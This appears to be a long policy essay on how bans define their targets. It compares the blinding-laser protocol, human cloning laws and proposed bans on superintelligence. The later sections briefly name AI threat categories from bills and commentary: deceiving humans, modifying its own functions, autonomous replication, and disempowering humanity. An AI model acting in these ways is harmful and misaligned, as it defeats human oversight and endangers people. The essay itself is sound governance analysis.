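Their chance came in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the 1980 convention, mainly to tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden pressed the other governments to leave room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries supported one on blinding lasers, and the United States was the only delegation to oppose it outright. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said that the difficulties the protocol would create for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

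The United States changed its position within nine months. Norinco's sales campaign showed that the weapons would soon spread. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programs, many of them previously unknown to the public, and in July 51 members of Congress asked Defense Secretary William Perry to renounce deliberate blinding. The Army still signed a production contract for the LCMS on August 31. The next day Perry announced a policy against lasers designed to blind permanently, and much of its wording later appeared in the protocol. The Pentagon ordered an end to the LCMS program on October 5, eight days before the conference adopted the treaty.

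Perry had found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of warfare. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on blinding lasers without fully fielding one.

This supports the view that states find it easiest to ban weapons they don't much need. But the LCMS program was still active when Perry intervened. Peters reports a contract for 50 weapons and 25 training versions, part of a plan to buy about 2,500. Arkin puts the first order at 20. Part of the Army evidently still wanted the weapon, so its low value can't fully explain its cancellation.

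The conference did not ban production. Ten states wanted to, but four objected that a production ban would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. States may therefore still develop, build and store the weapons. Austria also proposed an article requiring states to consult each other about compliance problems, but the conference never finished discussing it.

After the wording was settled, a US Army legal memo argued in November 1995 that the conference had meant to forbid only mass blinding and had not made it illegal to blind an individual soldier. Two members of Congress complained that this would make the protocol meaningless. Defense Secretary William Perry rejected the memo's reading in May 1996 and said that the Pentagon had no intention of spending money on weapons it couldn't use.

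### Reported use before the treaty

The protocol entered into force on July 30, 1998. It had 99 parties in February 2011 and 109 by the end of April 2018, the latest count in Wikipedia's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*.

Crootof calls the blinding laser ban by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. She writes that no signatory has ever violated it and that no state has ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. She was answering Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which offered the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons. When the treaty took effect, an ICRC press release, which appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), called blinding lasers the first weapon since 1868 that states had outlawed before anyone deployed it on the battlefield.

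US intelligence documents cast doubt on both statements about earlier use. *Anti-Personnel Lasers*, a 1998 page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), claims that Iraqi lasers caused over 4,000 "documented eye casualties" among Iranian soldiers during the war of 1980 to 1988. It says the number was high enough to indicate that Iraq used some lasers specifically to cause casualties.

*Iraq: 4000 soldiers said to be injured by lasers*, on LaserPointerSafety.com, traces the claim. Much of the FAS text comes from an August 1990 bulletin by US military medical intelligence, which doesn't contain the figure of 4000. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org attributes the figure to a June 1997 CIA document in GulfLink, a collection of declassified papers on Gulf War illnesses. He told the site in 2018 that the document was authentic but its provenance was "a bit difficult to establish".

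The evidence that Iraqi lasers injured some soldiers is stronger than the evidence for the figure of 4,000, which depends on one document of uncertain origin. According to Human Rights Watch, US military medical intelligence considered such injuries "highly probable" because of numerous reports and Iraq's known purchases of lasers. The claim of deliberate blinding is also weaker than it first looks. According to the FAS page, tank-mounted rangefinders were the most likely source, Iraqi troops only "possibly" used them to blind people, and there was no confirmation that Iraq had fielded dedicated laser weapons.

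Crootof could therefore be right in the treaty's narrow sense even if Iraqi crews blinded thousands of people, because a rangefinder is not a weapon "specifically designed" to blind, and the treaty didn't yet exist. If a member state did the same today, Article 1 would not cover it, because its purpose test leaves out devices that are used to blind but were designed for something else. The state would more plausibly be breaking Article 2, the treaty's vaguest article, by failing to take precautions. Article 3 would not excuse it, because the blinding would be deliberate.

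In 1987 the CIA claimed that Soviet forces had deliberately blinded Chinese troops with lasers in 1969 and later Afghan fighters, as Laser Wars reports in *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters*. The entire section on these incidents is blacked out in the released version, so outsiders can't assess the evidence. It is therefore safer to say, as Peters does, that states banned the weapon before its *widespread* deployment.

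### Laser incidents since 1995

In April 1997, after the conference had adopted the protocol but before it took effect, a laser injured the eyes of Jack Daly, a US Navy officer aboard a Canadian military helicopter. He suspected that the laser came from a Russian ship. Daly (1999) told Congress that other countries were exploiting the treaty's definition, which covers only lasers that cause permanent blindness.

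Later cases follow the same pattern. In 2018 the Pentagon said Chinese lasers near Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew. China rejected both accusations. In November 2025 Britain said a Russian ship, the Yantar, had pointed lasers at its pilots. None of these governments reported permanent blindness. The protocol also applies only to armed conflict, and the countries involved were not at war with each other. Austria had proposed applying it in peacetime too, but the conference left this out of the text.

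Wartime accidents can also fall outside the ban. Lund, Hacker and colleagues (2008), in *Ocular laser bioeffects in Operation Iraqi Freedom*, warned that the growing use of very bright lasers in Iraq could expose people accidentally and leave them with temporary or persistent symptoms. Article 3 would exempt an accident that blinded someone, as long as the army was using the laser legitimately.

These incidents resemble what Altman found around other red lines, where states did as much as they could without crossing them. Armies were already interested in dazzling before 1995, so the incidents don't show that the protocol pushed anyone toward it. Crootof thinks the ban succeeded partly because dazzlers were available, since a temporary effect can often achieve the same military goal as permanent blinding. The protocol has no inspections and doesn't ban production, so the absence of confirmed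 violations is weak evidence of what states may have in storage.

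## How bans on human cloning draw their line

A cloned child would be easier to tell from an ordinary child than a blinding laser is from a rangefinder. A child conceived from an egg and a sperm gets half of its nuclear DNA (the DNA in the nucleus of each cell) from each parent, while a clone gets all of it from one person, and there are almost no cases in between. But a law that applied only after birth would come too late, so lawmakers have to draw the line at an earlier step, where the facts are harder to establish.

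### From a cell to a child

The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep used *somatic cell nuclear transfer*. A somatic cell is any cell of the body other than an egg or sperm. *The Prospect of Human Cloning*, a 2003 law review article by Daar, describes the procedure. A law could intervene at four points in it.

1. *Making the embryo.* A scientist removes the nucleus from an unfertilized egg and inserts the nucleus of a donor's body cell, such as a skin cell. An electrical pulse then starts the egg developing, much as a sperm would.
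2. *Growing it.* The embryo divides in a dish. It has four to eight cells after about two days. At about six days it is a blastocyst, which contains the stem cells that researchers want.
3. *Implanting it.* A doctor places the embryo in a woman's uterus, usually at the two-day stage.
4. *Birth.* If the pregnancy succeeds, the child is a genetic copy of the donor.

Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, and reproductive cloning both begin with making a cloned embryo. In research cloning, scientists then take the stem cells and destroy the embryo. In reproductive cloning, a doctor places the embryo in a woman. Someone can therefore practice much of what reproductive cloning requires without intending to produce a child. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, part of a 2015 report that argues for banning both kinds, warns that each discovery brings a cloned child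 closer. But the remaining step is still all or nothing, because a doctor either places the embryo in a woman or doesn't.

After a birth, a laboratory could confirm a clone by comparing the child's nuclear DNA with the donor's. Suppose a test reads 20 places in the DNA where people vary. Everyone has two copies of each, and the donor's ordinary child would share at least one with the donor but match both only by chance. If that chance were one in three at each place, the chance of matching both copies at all 20 would be (1/3)²⁰, or about one in 3.5 billion. A clone would match at all 20, as would an identical twin, but twins are normally the same age. The test needs a sample from the donor because a clone's genes alone don't show that the person is a copy.

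A cloned embryo in a laboratory is genetically distinct, but outsiders would struggle to find or recognize it. It is a fraction of a millimeter wide and looks much like any other embryo under a microscope, and fertility clinics already have much of the equipment needed to make one.

### The Clonaid claim

On December 27, 2002, Brigitte Boisselier, the head of the company Clonaid, announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. Clonaid grew out of the Raëlian movement, a religious group that believes extraterrestrials created humanity. Boisselier promised DNA tests, and Michael Guillen, a former television science editor, agreed to arrange them with independent experts. He suspended the effort in early January because the experts had no access to the family. Clonaid later claimed more births but never produced DNA evidence for any of them.

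When Clonaid claimed to have cloned a human, nobody had to argue about what counts as a clone. A simple DNA test would have shown whether the claim was true, and because Clonaid never supplied one, scientists had no reason to believe it. A test like this could not have resolved the dispute over the purpose of the American LCMS laser.

But the DNA test works only on people who agree to take it. If a couple secretly had a cloned child, the pregnancy and baby would look ordinary, and nobody would have a reason to ask for a sample. It is reasonable to infer that no human clone exists, since no case has been confirmed and the procedure is difficult, but nobody has verified this directly.

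### What the laws forbid

The Council of Europe, an organization of European states separate from the European Union, defines cloning by its result. Article 1 of its *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being" and defines "genetically identical" as sharing "the same nuclear gene set".

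The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection* (1998) gives the reasons for the wording "nuclear gene set". "Nuclear" excludes the genes of the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, which a clone gets from the egg. Without that word, a lawyer could argue that a clone made with a stranger's egg was not identical to the person cloned. "Gene set" allows for the small mutations that arise during development, which make even identical twins differ slightly. The protocol also doesn't apply to fertility drugs, which can lead to twins.

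The word "seeking" makes the cloning protocol's ban partly a purpose test, like the one in the laser protocol. But intent is much easier to infer for cloning, because hardly anyone would implant a cloned embryo except to produce a child. The cloning protocol leaves a bigger gap by letting each country define "human being". If a country counts an embryo as a human being, the protocol also forbids cloning embryos for research there. Otherwise it forbids only attempts to produce a cloned child.

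Nineteen countries signed the protocol on the first day. Britain refused because it found the protocol too strict, and Germany because it found it not strict enough, according to Abel (1998), in *1997 California Legislative Service 688 (West)*. The protocol took effect on March 1, 2001, and the Council of Europe calls it the only binding international instrument in the area.

British law shows how an old definition can fail to cover a new technique. A 1990 act required a license to create or use human embryos outside the body, and it defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", as ICLR's *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* records. Cloning doesn't involve fertilization, so Bruno Quintavalle, an anti-abortion campaigner, argued in court that the act didn't cover it. The High Court agreed on November 15, 2001. After that, the fertility regulator could no longer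 block reproductive cloning by refusing a license, according to the Department of Health's (2001) notes on the law that followed.

After the High Court ruled that the UK regulator had no authority over cloned embryos, Parliament closed the gap in 19 days. The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". Higher courts later overturned the ruling and held that the regulator did have authority over cloned embryos, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Select Committee on Science and Technology Fifth Report*. By then, the Act had drawn the line at implantation, so scientists could make cloned embryos under license but nobody could try to produce a child from one.

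The UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* replaced this ban with a list of what is allowed. A doctor may place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman. The embryo must come from an egg from a woman's ovaries and a sperm from a man's testes, with no altered DNA and no added cells. This rules out clones without describing how to make one. It also rules out techniques not yet invented in 2008, including harmless ones, unless Parliament makes an exception.

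The United States has no federal ban, although Congress has considered many. In 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 to outlaw all human cloning, including for research, and it passed the bill again in 2003. The Senate voted on neither. A 2007 bill against implanting cloned embryos failed in the House by 204 to 213. Members of both parties opposed cloning to produce children, but Republicans generally wanted to ban research cloning as well, while Democrats generally wanted to protect it. The New Atlantis counted seven states in 2015 that banned all human cloning and ten that banned only reproductive cloning, while more than half had no law on cloning.

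American bills and statutes usually define cloning by technique, which makes them easier to evade. California's 1997 law, the first in the country, covers putting the nucleus of a human cell into "a human egg cell from which the nucleus has been removed" in order to start a pregnancy. Daar found two gaps in nearly identical wording in Louisiana. It does not cover the use of cow eggs, into which researchers had put human DNA. It also does not cover inserting the new nucleus before removing the egg's own, as a team in China had done.

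Canada's 2004 law avoids both problems. It defines a human clone as an embryo whose chromosomes all come from a single person, fetus or embryo, whatever technique produced it.

A ban can also be worded too broadly. A 1997 Florida bill would have made it a felony to clone any human DNA. Laboratories routinely copy, or "clone", short pieces of DNA for medicines, genetic research and police work. A biotechnology lobbyist told the press that the bill's sponsors withdrew it when they realized it would have halted biomedical research in the state.

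### The United Nations and the embryo

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning alone. They left out research cloning because they thought a broader ban could never win the near-unanimous support that a UN treaty needs, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003).

By 2003 countries were divided between two drafts. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries wanted to ban all human cloning. Belgium and 13 co-sponsors wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each country prohibit, suspend or regulate other kinds, as UN News (2003) reported. The Washington Times (2003) pointed out that the United States' position was stricter than its own law.

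On November 6, 2003, Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed putting off the question for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Belgium, Britain, China and Japan voted for the delay, while the United States and Costa Rica voted against it. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, India's delegate told the committee that all states agreed on banning reproductive cloning but not on how to do it.

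A year later, negotiators gave up on a treaty and turned to a nonbinding declaration. It called on states to ban every form of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. This could mean that states should ban all cloning because all of it is incompatible with human dignity, or that they should ban only the forms that are incompatible, with each government deciding which those are. South Africa's delegate called the wording deliberately ambiguous. Britain voted against the declaration because the phrase "human life" could imply a ban on research cloning.

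The General Assembly adopted the declaration on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 countries were absent, so fewer than half of the 191 members voted in favor. Seven countries later said they had meant to vote yes. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, the official record of the talks, lists every country's vote. The 84 countries voted for a text rather than ratifying a treaty, although The New Atlantis writes that they "ratified" the declaration.

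Many countries that voted against the 2005 United Nations declaration on human cloning still opposed cloning to produce babies. In the United Nations account of the session, Belgium, India, China, Spain and France condemned this reproductive cloning after voting no. Norway had banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning at home but voted no because there was no consensus. Spain had co-sponsored a ban on both in 2003, but by 2005 its delegate favored therapeutic cloning. Singapore's delegate complained that states had been unanimous against reproductive cloning and that others had "hijacked" the initiative.

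Nearly all governments accepted a clear line against cloning babies, but they failed to put it in a treaty. Supporters of a total ban rejected a treaty limited to cloned babies because it might have seemed to approve of making cloned embryos and destroying them. Schelling's theory explains why parties might converge on an obvious boundary when each mainly wants agreement, but many governments here cared more about what the line would permit. The declaration, which the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites, is a weak precedent because it is vague and non-binding and passed on a divided vote.

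### Cases near the line

New techniques have since tested these definitions. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the nuclear DNA of a woman with faulty mitochondria into a donor's egg with healthy ones. The child has two genetic parents and a tiny amount of DNA from the donor. The 2008 act let the British government permit this by regulation, which it did in 2015. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born using the technique. The exception is narrow and written into law, and Britain has not used it as a step towards allowing cloned babies.

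Also in 2025, scientists in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into human eggs whose own nuclei had been removed, got the eggs to discard about half of the chromosomes, and fertilized them with sperm. The resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The procedure begins the same way as cloning, but if it ever worked, the child would have two genetic parents and would not be a copy of anyone.

Read literally, the laws treat a pregnancy from each of these techniques differently:

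| Technique | European cloning protocol | British act of 2008 | California's 1997 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear transfer into a human egg | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Nuclear transfer into a cow egg | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Splitting an embryo to make twins | Forbidden | Unclear | Not covered |
| Mitochondrial replacement | Not covered | Forbidden, with an exception for serious disease | Arguably forbidden |
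| An egg made from a skin cell, then fertilized | Not covered | Forbidden | Arguably forbidden |
| Editing an embryo's genes | Not covered | Forbidden | Not covered |

The European protocol tracks copying most closely. California's wording misses some copies and may catch children who are not copies at all.

Heritable editing, which changes genes that a child can pass on, is harder to define than cloning because it comes in degrees. An edit might change one letter of DNA or thousands. It is also harder to detect, because everyone is born with dozens of new mutations and a small edit could pass for one of them.

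In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Cloning bans did not cover this, although the European convention to which the cloning protocol belongs forbids changes meant to be inherited. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. China then amended its criminal law, effective 2021, to cover implanting edited or cloned embryos. In 2025, three cell and gene therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, while start-ups in the United States announced plans to research it.

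He Jiankui edited the genes of embryos that became babies within about six years of the invention of CRISPR, the editing tool he used, whereas nobody is known to have cloned a baby in the three decades since Dolly's birth. Editing an embryo is much easier than cloning a person, and preventing disease gives people a stronger reason to try it, so the clearer line against cloning may not explain the difference.

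The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory is a numerical line at step 2. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984, and Parliament wrote it into the 1990 act. The number is a convention, but it is close to a visible change in the embryo. Around day 14 the *primitive streak* appears, a thickening that marks the future axis of the body, and after that the embryo can rarely split into twins. The 1990 act counted the days from the mixing of egg and sperm, which never happens in cloning, so the 2008 act counted them from when "the process of creating the embryo began".

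For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab didn't restrict research in practice, because embryos didn't survive that long in a dish. In 2016 two teams kept them alive for 12 or 13 days. Five years later, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed culture beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work and recommended case-by-case review where national law allows it. In late 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed a new limit of 28 days. Scientific opinion had begun to shift soon after the limit started to constrain research, although British law had not changed.

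Counting days doesn't work at all for embryo models, which scientists build from stem cells without fertilization, because the models can start at a later stage of development. In 2025 the same society banned implanting such models or growing them to the point where they might survive. These rules limit what researchers do with the models rather than how old the models are.

### Danger and weak demand

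Even without a ban, few doctors would attempt to clone a person. Dolly's creators made 277 attempts, which produced 29 embryos to implant and one lamb. By 2010, about 1 to 3 percent of implanted embryos of cloned animals led to live births, according to The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*. At that rate, a human birth would take 33 to 100 implanted embryos. Many of the animals that survived were also unhealthy. In studies of cloned cattle, the median share with defects was 44 percent.

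Monkeys were harder still to clone. In 2010, an American team reported that it had transferred 67 cloned rhesus embryos to ten females and the only fetus to develop a heartbeat miscarried after 81 days. In January 2018, scientists in Shanghai announced the first primates cloned by Dolly's method, two long-tailed macaques. They had implanted 21 females with 79 embryos made from fetal cells, and two healthy infants were born. They also implanted 42 females with 181 embryos made from adult cells, which anyone copying a living adult would have to use, but both infants born died soon afterwards.

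Few people have a strong reason to take such risks. If both members of a couple carry the gene for Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal disorder of the nervous system, each of their children has a one-in-four chance of inheriting the disease. They could avoid it by cloning either parent, but also by using donor sperm or testing embryos before implantation. Daar, who opposes a ban, expects cloning would be a last resort even if it became safe.

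Early American policy also rested largely on safety. President Clinton's bioethics commission agreed in 1997 that cloning was too dangerous to try on people, but it did not agree on the deeper moral objections and proposed only a temporary moratorium. The Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over human cloning in 1998 and said it would refuse permission because of unresolved safety questions. If cloning became safe, both positions would need a new justification. Daar notes that many people condemned in vitro fertilization before they accepted it. But 88 percent of Americans told Gallup in 1997 that cloning humans would be morally wrong, and many of their objections would remain even if cloning succeeded more often.

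Oregon is a rough test of how much the legal line matters. In 2013, when the state had no law on cloning and the country had no federal ban, scientists there cloned human embryos and took stem cells from them. They found this kind of cloning useful and went ahead despite a UN declaration that many governments read as forbidding it. No one is known to have tried to turn such an embryo into a child, which was dangerous and which few people wanted. Funding rules, the FDA's claim of authority and professional norms still applied in Oregon, however.

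## Defining superintelligence in a ban

Lawmakers can define a human clone by its genes, but a superintelligent system would have no such marker. A ban therefore has to define the system by what it can do, even though by most definitions nobody has built one yet. The proposed definitions differ on which abilities count and which people the system has to outperform.

### What an inspector would have to observe

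The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) later quoted that sentence in a draft bill on data centers. The sentence does not define superintelligence, but the statement's short preamble describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

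An inspector applying that description would have to compare the system with the best people in nearly every kind of mental work. "Essentially all" allows exceptions without specifying how many. A system that outperformed everyone at hacking and weapons design but was mediocre at teaching, negotiating and writing novels would probably not meet the description. The statement is a political demand rather than a draft law, but a law that copied its wording would apply only very late in AI's development.

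In early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw any AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23, when Sanders introduced the bill, the sponsors' summary of it had changed. Their press release, reposted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

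The early wording could arguably have covered chatbots already on sale, which match ordinary people at translation, programming and exam questions. "Exceeds" and "most domains" narrow it, but an inspector would still need to know whether to compare the system with an average adult or an expert. The inspector would also need a list of domains, and the result can depend on how they are grouped. Suppose the list has ten domains and a model beats human experts in six, including algebra, geometry and statistics. That is most of them, so the model is illegal. If the company persuades the regulator to count the three kinds of mathematics as one domain, the model wins in four out of eight, which is only half, and becomes legal.

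The definition of AGI that Tegmark used in his debate with Ball avoids this dispute by using a fixed list of abilities. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, led the group that published it in October 2025, and Tegmark was one of many co-authors. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. An inspector would test a system on each ability and add up the scores.

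This is much easier to apply, but it measures breadth more than danger. A model gets the same maximum of 10 points for mathematics whether it is as good as an educated adult or better than every living mathematician. A model with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory would score 90% and not count as AGI, however good it was at breaking into computers. If a law forbade only a score of 100%, a company could comply by leaving one ability out and selling it as a separate product.

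The Sanders–Casar bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Evaluators can test for each ability separately, which is more practical than comparing an AI with all of human thought. But any chatbot that can bluff in a card game can deceive humans, so the bill would need to specify how much deception counts, and in what circumstances.

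The House version instead uses a training-compute threshold for its temporary pause on advanced AI, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The two bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, went to committee and face long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that Congress must "ban artificial superintelligence" and that this couldn't wait until 2027, VOA reported. Her post didn't define the term, but she presumably meant the definition in the House bill, which she had helped introduce.

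### Defining the danger by its outcome

Some campaigners define the AI they want to ban by what it might do to humans, rather than by how it compares with them. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI safety, criticizes proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argues that such a ban could apply only after the extinction, when nobody would be left to enforce it. The Sanders–Casar bill's category of AI able to destroy or disempower humanity is defined in the same way.

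Her objection goes too far if taken literally. An outcome definition can apply in advance, because "could" describes an ability that a system has before anyone uses it. Courts similarly convict people of dangerous driving when nobody was hurt. But the definition doesn't draw a bright line in advance, because there is no agreed test for the ability to cause extinction. Two experts could study the same model and disagree, and no evidence short of the catastrophe would be certain to settle the argument.

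Hernandez also expects companies to go as far as any vague term allows. She compares this to tax avoidance, where multinationals obey the letter of the law but still achieve perhaps 80 percent of what it was meant to prevent. She thinks a ban on AGI would probably follow the model of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits selling or using certain systems but not developing them, and relies mainly on fines. Companies could treat the fines as a cost of doing business.

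The American bill doesn't fit that prediction. It would forbid both developing and deploying superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies could lose their authorization to operate and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Such penalties are much harder to dismiss, but they also make vagueness more of a legal problem, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

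Hernandez wants lawmakers to define precursors instead, as she says nuclear treaties do. Her nuclear examples include 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. For AI she suggests, only as illustrations, the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically. She wants companies that cross such a line to be strictly liable, whatever they intended.

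The two nuclear quantities don't work as she describes. They come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency calls each a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a country could make a bomb. Inspectors use these figures to plan how much missing material they must be able to detect. The uranium figure counts only uranium-235, so at 20 percent enrichment, the minimum for "highly enriched", it corresponds to 125 kg of uranium.

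No general treaty forbids a country to own 8 kg of plutonium. Japan legally owns more than 40 tonnes under IAEA safeguards, while a country that diverted even 7 kg to a bomb program would be breaking its safeguards agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", and it doesn't define either term. Hernandez's missile figures, a 500 kg payload and a range of 300 km, come from an informal export-control arrangement that doesn't ban owning missiles either.

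The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is closer to what she has in mind. It limited Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg in gaseous form, or the equivalent. Iran exceeded the limit in July 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal. The numerical limit didn't prevent the violation, but it let the IAEA confirm it quickly, and nobody disputed the finding.

Nuclear law therefore combines a broad prohibition with precise figures that guide inspections. A ban on superintelligence could likewise be written in general terms, with a measurable threshold to determine which projects inspectors examine. This would work only if inspectors could recognize a prohibited system, and an AI that could disempower humanity is far harder to recognize than a bomb.

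TsviBT, who writes on the forum LessWrong, asked whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are a problem, given that the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Whether a killing is murder, for example, can depend on what the killer intended and believed. Hernandez replies that society can absorb a mistaken verdict of manslaughter, whereas a mistake about AGI could end civilization.

Hernandez's reply shows that missing a dangerous system would be very harmful, but this doesn't necessarily favor a precise definition. The 1899 declaration on gas was precise about projectiles but didn't cover the canisters. If missing a dangerous system is much worse than banning a harmless one, lawmakers could also keep a vague definition and resolve every doubt against the developer. That would forbid many useful systems, and she warns that states will reject a ban that blocks beneficial progress.

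A better objection to the analogy with murder is that courts judge a killing after it has happened. A licensing agency could apply a fuzzy standard earlier. The Sanders–Casar bill would make companies submit their plans before development begins. In *Statement* (September 2026), Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, also called for licensing before development, and for a halt to "the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI builds better AI without human input. But a licensing agency settles hard cases only for the companies it regulates, so rival governments would still have to agree on what the standard meant.

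### A purpose test for AI

The treaty on blinding lasers needs no measurable limit because it bans weapons based on what they were designed to do. A law could similarly ban designing AI with the aim of making it superintelligent. At present, that aim would often be easy to prove. Meta has a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. These names are evidence of intent, as was Norinco's sales leaflet, which advertised a laser's effect on soldiers' eyes.

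Companies would presumably stop saying that they aim to build superintelligence once that aim became a crime. Suppose a firm has a superintelligence laboratory whose stated goal is to build AI that outperforms people at all intellectual work. After the ban, the firm renames it the "scientific assistance group" and says its goal is to cure diseases. Investigators with access to the firm's records could check whether anything besides the name and stated goal had changed.

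| What the firm changes | What investigators could still find |
|---|---|
| It renames the group and removes "superintelligence" from its website | Old investor presentations and staff messages that describe the same project |
| It calls the model a tool for discovering drugs | Training data and tests covering law, persuasion and hacking |
| It splits the project into separate models for mathematics, coding and biology | Budgets or software for combining them later |
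| It sets an official target just below the level of human experts | Bonuses for beating the experts, or forecasts that the model will |
| It stops writing its aims down | Spending on computers far beyond what the stated product needs, and testimony from employees |

The tests researchers use to decide whether a training run succeeded would be especially revealing, because researchers need them to do their work. Employees might also come forward. The Los Angeles Times reported that several current employees of AI companies, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill.

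This evidence would expose a firm that only pretended to make a drug-discovery tool, but it would be less useful against a firm that sells a general assistant. That firm has an ordinary commercial reason to make its product good at law, coding and biology, and to improve it each year. The product's training data, tests and budget could look much the same whether or not anyone at the firm hoped to reach superintelligence. The firm could point to a legitimate use, as the Pentagon did for its laser rifle. A ban on AI could follow the laser treaty and apply even if superintelligence were only one of a firm's aims, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the firm had that aim.

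A firm might also reach superintelligence without aiming for it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that new abilities emerge as a model gets better at predicting its training data, and that it was not at all clear beforehand which ones would appear at which stage. Unlike the designers of a blinding laser, who know that it will blind people, the designers of a language model may find out what it can do only when they test it.

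A law could close part of this gap by judging developers on what they knew instead of what they wanted. The Sanders–Casar bill would punish people who *recklessly* break certain provisions. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An internal forecast that the next model would beat experts in most fields would be evidence against the managers who went ahead, even if their official goal was a better coding assistant. But this would give managers a reason not to commission forecasts, so the law would also have to require forecasts.

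President Trump has made the word less useful as evidence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September 2026 he announced that government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. A VOA article on military decisions has since used "SI" for what is "commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI". If companies adopt the new usage, a plan to "build superintelligence" may just mean a plan to build AI. A purpose test would then have to spell out the forbidden aim, which brings back the problem of defining superintelligence.

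A purpose test would be even weaker between countries. A government can seize records from a company at home but not from a foreign laboratory, and it is unlikely to publish the plans of any secret program of its own.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

*Governance of superintelligence*, written in 2023 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It said that stopping anyone from creating superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", and that even a global surveillance regime might not be enough. Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, now propose to limit it. Their OpenAI essay of November 30, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if its developers align it perfectly with human aims.

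Altman and Brockman's two principles are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They want the criteria at the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which is how well people can follow and check what a model is doing. They don't propose an outright ban or give a figure for how far AI may exceed people, and they accept that applying the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". In a post accompanying the essay, which appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

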